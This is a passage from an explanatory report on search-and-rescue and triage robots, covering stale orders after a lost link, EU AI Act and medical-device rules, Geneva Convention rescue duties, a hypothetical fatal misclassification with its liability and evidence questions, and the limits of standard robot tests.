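The medical manager has to define "urgent" using signs that the robot can detect. The Triage Challenge's time limits are a starting point. They allow five minutes for severe bleeding and ten for serious airway or breathing injuries, so a 12-minute delay would be too long for either. For the apartment block, the manager might tell the robot to go back at once if it detects any sign, even a doubtful one, of severe bleeding or trouble breathing, and otherwise to keep searching until the turn-back time. If crews are more than an hour away,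 the manager may choose a different instruction, but should do so before the robot leaves.

Old orders may no longer apply when the link returns. Suppose the search lead sent an order at 20:10 to check the cracked wing, and the safety officer closed that wing at 20:20. The robot reconnects at 20:25 and receives both messages. If it acts on the first before reading the second, it will drive into a closed area. It should first send its short casualty report, then read every waiting message, apply the safety limits and ask its controller to confirm the next task. Each order needs to include the time it was sent, since a congested network may deliver a new message before an old one. Any task left unfinished when the link broke should also wait for confirmation, unless stopping would put someone in danger.

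The people outside need a deadline as well. If the robot has not reappeared ten minutes after its latest turn-back time, the search lead should mark the basement as unsearched and decide whether to send another robot or a crew. Until the robot returns, the people outside cannot tell whether it has found nobody or is stuck behind a door with a casualty's position in its memory.

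## What does the law require, and who answers for mistakes?

The law places duties on the people and organisations that make and use a robot, because a court cannot hold the robot itself responsible for a mistake. The European Union has detailed rules for AI that sets priorities in emergencies, though the main duties do not apply yet. Medical-device law may also apply, and in war the Geneva Conventions limit the reasons for treating one person before another. If a robot's mistake kills someone, the family's claim for compensation depends mostly on other laws.

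### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(d) covers AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches services such as firefighters and medical aid, or prioritizes their dispatch, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

Point 5(d) is awkwardly worded and, read literally, covers AI that dispatches triage systems but not the triage systems themselves. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) follows the literal reading in one list, but elsewhere classifies triage systems themselves as high-risk. The second reading makes much more sense. The guidelines will not be binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects regulators to use them as a benchmark, according to its summary, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify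 When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

The draft suggests the following results for rescue systems.

| System | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Drone that only reports where people are | Covered by point 5(d), but exempt |
| Robot that ranks casualties | High-risk |
| Software that recommends which building crews should search first | High-risk |
| Flood forecast with no link to dispatching | Not covered |

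One example in the draft, very close to a search drone, is a commander's device that combines data from responders, rescue robots and drones to show casualties' locations and body temperatures. The device is exempt because it organises facts without evaluating them for triage. A drone that only locates people should be exempt for the same reason, but would probably lose the exemption if its software also sorted them by urgency.

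A maker that claims the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system and must register it, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. EU data protection law defines profiling as using personal data to evaluate something about a person, including their health. Software that estimates how badly an identifiable person is hurt might therefore be high-risk even if it ranks nobody.

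Leaving the final decision to a medic does not exempt a ranking system either. The draft classifies software that flags life-threatening calls in a queue as high-risk, even though a person decides which call to answer first. It is less clear whether point 5(d) covers a planner that only chooses a robot's route, because the draft does not discuss whether sending a robot counts as dispatching an emergency service.

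The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. A model already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. But if the maker intends it for public authorities, both maker and user must comply by 2 August 2030. A city fire service could therefore buy a triage robot in 2027 and use it for about three years before these duties applied.

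### Duties of makers and rescue services

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data to train and test it, and write technical documentation, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Union's *Article 14* also requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. That awareness may not be enough to prevent overreliance, since people in the mock building fire followed a robot even when it had just guided them badly.

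The European Commission's *Article 26* lists separate duties for a fire service that uses the system. The service must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If the service has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the maker and the regulator. It must report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A public service may not use a high-risk system that is not in the EU's register.

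The service must also inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The article makes no exception for emergencies. The service could inform conscious casualties through the robot's loudspeaker, but it could not inform an unconscious person before the decision.

### When triage software is a medical device

In the European Union, the legal requirements depend mainly on what the maker intends the software to do. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software for medical purposes such as diagnosing or monitoring an injury. A drone that looks for warm shapes has no such purpose, but a robot that measures breathing to decide who needs treatment probably does. Software that guides diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an independent body, and it belongs in the highest risk class if a wrong decision could kill someone. Triage software would likely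 fall into that class, and would then also be high-risk under the AI Act, with the 2028 deadline.

These rules may change. A December 2025 proposal would simplify device law and amend the AI Act's list of regulated products (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that device law would become the main framework for medical AI. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union (2026).

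US law also starts from intended use. Software for diagnosing or treating people generally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, but only if they can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals from sensors. A program that sorts casualties using findings a medic has typed in might therefore be exempt, but a robot that estimates a pulse from radar probably would not be, even if a medic approved every result.

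### The wounded and shipwrecked in war

The AI Act does not cover AI made exclusively for military use, but armies that use triage robots must still follow the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under Article 12 of the First and Second Conventions, "only urgent medical reasons" can justify treating one wounded person before another. Rank and nationality therefore cannot affect the order, and it would be hard to defend a robot that put a younger soldier ahead of an older one with the same injuries. Article 12 also forbids wilfully leaving the wounded without medical care, so an "expectant" label may justify delaying someone's care but not abandoning them.

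Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention also requires armies and navies to take "all possible measures" to find the shipwrecked, wounded and sick after each engagement. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017), in *Naval robots and rescue*, argue that uncrewed ships could make this duty almost meaningless. If the only vessels close enough to help cannot rescue anyone, there may be no possible measures to take. People in the water whom a crewed ship might have saved would then have no hope of rescue.

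Sparrow and colleagues want navies to give uncrewed vessels some ability to contribute to a rescue, and they base this on the reasons for the duty to rescue people at sea. Anyone at sea may need rescue, while most crews seldom have to provide it, so everyone who goes to sea benefits from the practice. Families need to know what happened to the missing, and an enemy in the water is no longer a fighter but a person in need. Sparrow and colleagues add that engineers have less personal reason than sailors to protect this practice, because they are unlikely ever to need rescue.

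A navy should not be able to escape the duty to rescue by buying only ships that cannot help, because its choice of ships determines what it can do after a battle. One objection is that torpedoes and mines can't rescue anyone either, and nobody has demanded that they do. Another is that the duty belongs to the warring parties, who need not fulfil it with any particular machine. Both objections have some force for a weapon that explodes on its target, but less for a ship that patrols for a month and takes over the work of a crewed vessel.

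The risk to the vessel is a better objection. Even crewed ships need not take unreasonable risks to rescue people, and a submarine that stops or transmits may reveal its position. But a vessel could still help in small ways. A surface vessel could drop a life raft or report where survivors are. Sparrow and colleagues mention devices that transmit only after the submarine that released them has left the area, and similar devices could mark survivors' positions. This would help survivors less than a crewed ship could, but much more than leaving without telling anyone.

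### A living casualty marked as dead

Suppose that in 2029, when the AI Act's main duties should apply, a newly bought robot finds Nadia, an unconscious woman of 40, in the rubble of a European apartment block. She breathes once every 7.5 seconds. The robot watches her chest for five seconds between two breaths, detects no movement and marks her as deceased. The operator sees a warning that the camera's view is poor but does not pass it on. A medic sees the black mark on her phone and walks past Nadia to reach someone else.

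Nadia dies. Doctors later estimate that she would have had a 70% chance of survival if the medic had treated her, compared with 10% without treatment.

The maker tested the robot on actors who breathed at least 12 times a minute, so every five-second check included a breath. It should have known that badly injured people can breathe more slowly. Its manual told medics to confirm every death, but the phone displayed the robot's guess exactly like a death a medic had confirmed. The maker could easily have had the robot watch for 30 seconds and report "no breathing detected" instead of "deceased", which would have been better than relying on a warning in the manual.

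The fire service had to train its staff and carry out the manual's instruction. If it never told medics that a robot might have made the black marks, it failed in this duty. The operator should have passed on the warning about the camera, although the service shares the blame if it gave one person four robots to watch.

The medic's responsibility is the hardest to judge. Repeating START's airway check would have taken her only seconds, but medics at a mass-casualty incident normally rely on each other's marks because checking everyone twice would delay treatment. A court would usually ask what a reasonable medic would have done in the same emergency. If she was trained to confirm the robot's marks, she was probably careless not to. If she had no way to tell that a machine had made the mark, most of the responsibility belongs to the maker and the service.

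### Who would pay

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software. Nadia's family would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her death, but not that the maker was careless. A court could order the maker to disclose evidence, and would presume a defect if the maker refused. The medic's mistake would not reduce what the maker owed the family.

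Claims against the fire service, the operator or the medic would depend on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

In the United States, the family would mostly rely on state law. They could claim that the robot's design was defective or its warnings inadequate, but courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. If the robot had gone through the FDA's strictest approval process, federal law would block many claims against its maker under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. Many states also protect public agencies and emergency workers from claims over ordinary carelessness. A family with a strong moral complaint might therefore be unable to sue anyone successfully.

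The family must also show that the error made a difference. Of 100 people in Nadia's condition, 90 would die without treatment. Treatment would save 60 of those 90, assuming it kills no one who would otherwise survive. The chance that the error caused her death is therefore 67%, which meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not".

If treatment had given her only a 40% chance, the figure would be 30 out of 90, or 33%, and the claim would normally fail. Courts in France and some US states can compensate for a lost chance of survival in medical cases, but English courts generally do not. Under the ordinary rule, makers have less financial reason to protect casualties with poor chances, who are often the people a robot is most likely to mistake for dead.

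### The records an investigation needs

Investigators would need several kinds of record to establish what happened to Nadia.

| What investigators need to establish | Record |
|---|---|
| Whether she was visibly breathing | Original video and sensor data, with times |
| Why the software marked her as deceased | Software version, settings, confidence and the findings it used |
| What the operator and medic knew | Copies of their screens, messages and training records |
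| Whether the maker knew of the fault | Test results, earlier incident reports and update history |
| Whether treatment could have saved her | Medical findings and the times when medics were free |

The automatic logs that the AI Act requires may not include all of this. A log could record "deceased, 20:14" without the video or the screen the medic saw. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since families generally have three years to claim under the new Product Liability Directive. The service should copy the records as soon as it suspects a serious error, before an update replaces the software or someone reuses the storage card. The robot, phones and radios also need matching clocks, or investigators may not be able to tell whether the warning arrived before the medic walked past.

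Good records can help other casualties too. Every robot with the same five-second check could make the same mistake, so the maker needs to hear about it quickly.

### What standard tests measure

ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes test methods for response robots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped develop these methods. In some tests, robots climb stairs, cross gaps and uneven ramps, pull loads and search a maze. Others measure radio range and how much detail an operator can see through the camera. In tests for small drones, pilots position the aircraft to read targets inside buckets.

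These tests let buyers compare machines and operators practise. Repeating them makes the results more reliable. A robot that fails one attempt in ten would complete 30 in a row only about 4% of the time, so 30 straight successes are good evidence that its failure rate on that course is below 10%. They do not show how it would perform on wet rubble that shifts during the run.

The tests for movement, radio and cameras also do not measure whether a robot can tell a living casualty from a dead one, or whether a medic would notice its mistake. DARPA's Triage Challenge scored casualty assessments, but it had too few casualties to rule out rare errors. If all 54 casualties in the 2026 final had been alive and a robot had marked none as dead, its true error rate could still have been about 5%. A robot would have to assess 299 living casualties without marking any as dead to show with 95% confidence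 that the rate is below 1%.

The choice of test casualties matters as much as the number. The maker in Nadia's case could have tested 299 actors with normal breathing and never found the fault. A useful test would include manikins that breathe very slowly, some of them under coats or dust. It would also include a few deliberately wrong marks, to measure how many the medics catch.
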